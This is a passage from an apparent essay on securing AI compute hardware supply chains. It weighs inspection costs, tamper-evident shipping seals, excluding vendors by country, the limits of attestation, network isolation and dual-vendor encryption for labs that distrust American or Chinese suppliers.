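Checking the units is cheap by comparison. If a technician spends half an hour on each server, inspecting seals and parts while the verifier runs, 12,500 servers take 6,250 hours. At $100 an hour, this costs $625,000, about 0.016% of the $4 billion the accelerators would cost. Writing the verification software, maintaining the expected values and isolating the network would cost far more, especially if isolation slows researchers down.

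Shipping precautions are also fairly simple. Factory staff photograph a seal with a random pattern, such as glitter in varnish, and send the picture separately from the crate. The buyer compares the seal with the picture on arrival. An interceptor who breaks the seal can't easily recreate the pattern, whereas NSA staff were able to reseal Cisco's boxes. The factory can also send a list of the devices' public keys ahead, so that the buyer notices if someone has swapped a device.

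The combined rule is therefore the best of the three for this lab, provided the lab excludes vendors selectively. Exclusion makes most sense for management controllers, switches and other parts that accept updates and have good substitutes. For transceivers, encryption and a stockpile are better until other makers can produce enough.

### What if American suppliers are foreign too?

A buyer in Germany, India or Brazil has reason to ask the same questions about American companies. The NSA intercepted Cisco equipment on its way to foreign customers, and the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG. The US government can also restrict exports of accelerators. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

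Excluding vendors by country severely limits such a buyer's choices. A German lab that bans American accelerators loses nearly all the best ones, and the main alternatives for large clusters are Chinese, which Germany may trust even less. An American lab, though, loses almost nothing by banning Chinese servers. A Chinese lab can choose domestic chips, but it has to accept lower performance or use more of them.

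Attestation also protects this buyer less. Nvidia issues the certificates for its own accelerators, so a US agency with Nvidia's cooperation could obtain a valid identity for an altered accelerator. The German lab could still detect tampering by criminals or states that don't have Nvidia's help. It should run the verification software on its own computers, because a check that depends on an American online service would fail if that service stopped working.

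An open design such as Caliptra helps a little, because German or Chinese engineers can read it without anyone's permission. ABI Research also lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, as a core member of CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra. But according to the alliance, a committee made up of Caliptra's four founding companies, all American, decides major technical questions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds it unclear what rival states would need before they could all trust the same hardware, and suggests that it might take years of joint work. Open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique sufficiently protects against tampering during chip design and manufacture, and recommend combining several.

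For these buyers, isolation matters more than knowing who made the chips. The bandwidth cap works the same way whether an implant is Chinese or American. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies this approach to existing AI hardware. Its design starts with guards and access controls, and no confidential data leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The hardware that enforces the cap then matters most, and it is simple enough for a country to build itself or inspect thoroughly. That is far more realistic than designing its own accelerator.

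A buyer can also combine suppliers that are unlikely to cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues want every connection between sites to pass through two network encryptors from different makers. A German lab could use an American device and a European one with separate keys, so an eavesdropper would have to defeat both. If each device had an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both did would be 0.25%.

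Using two devices works for encryption because the data can pass through both. Accelerators can't be combined this way, since a single compromised one can damage the calculation it handles. Isolation also doesn't help if the US government blocks the next shipment. A foreign lab can keep its present cluster running for years with stockpiled spares, but it will still depend on future shipments for chips that Nvidia hasn't designed yet.
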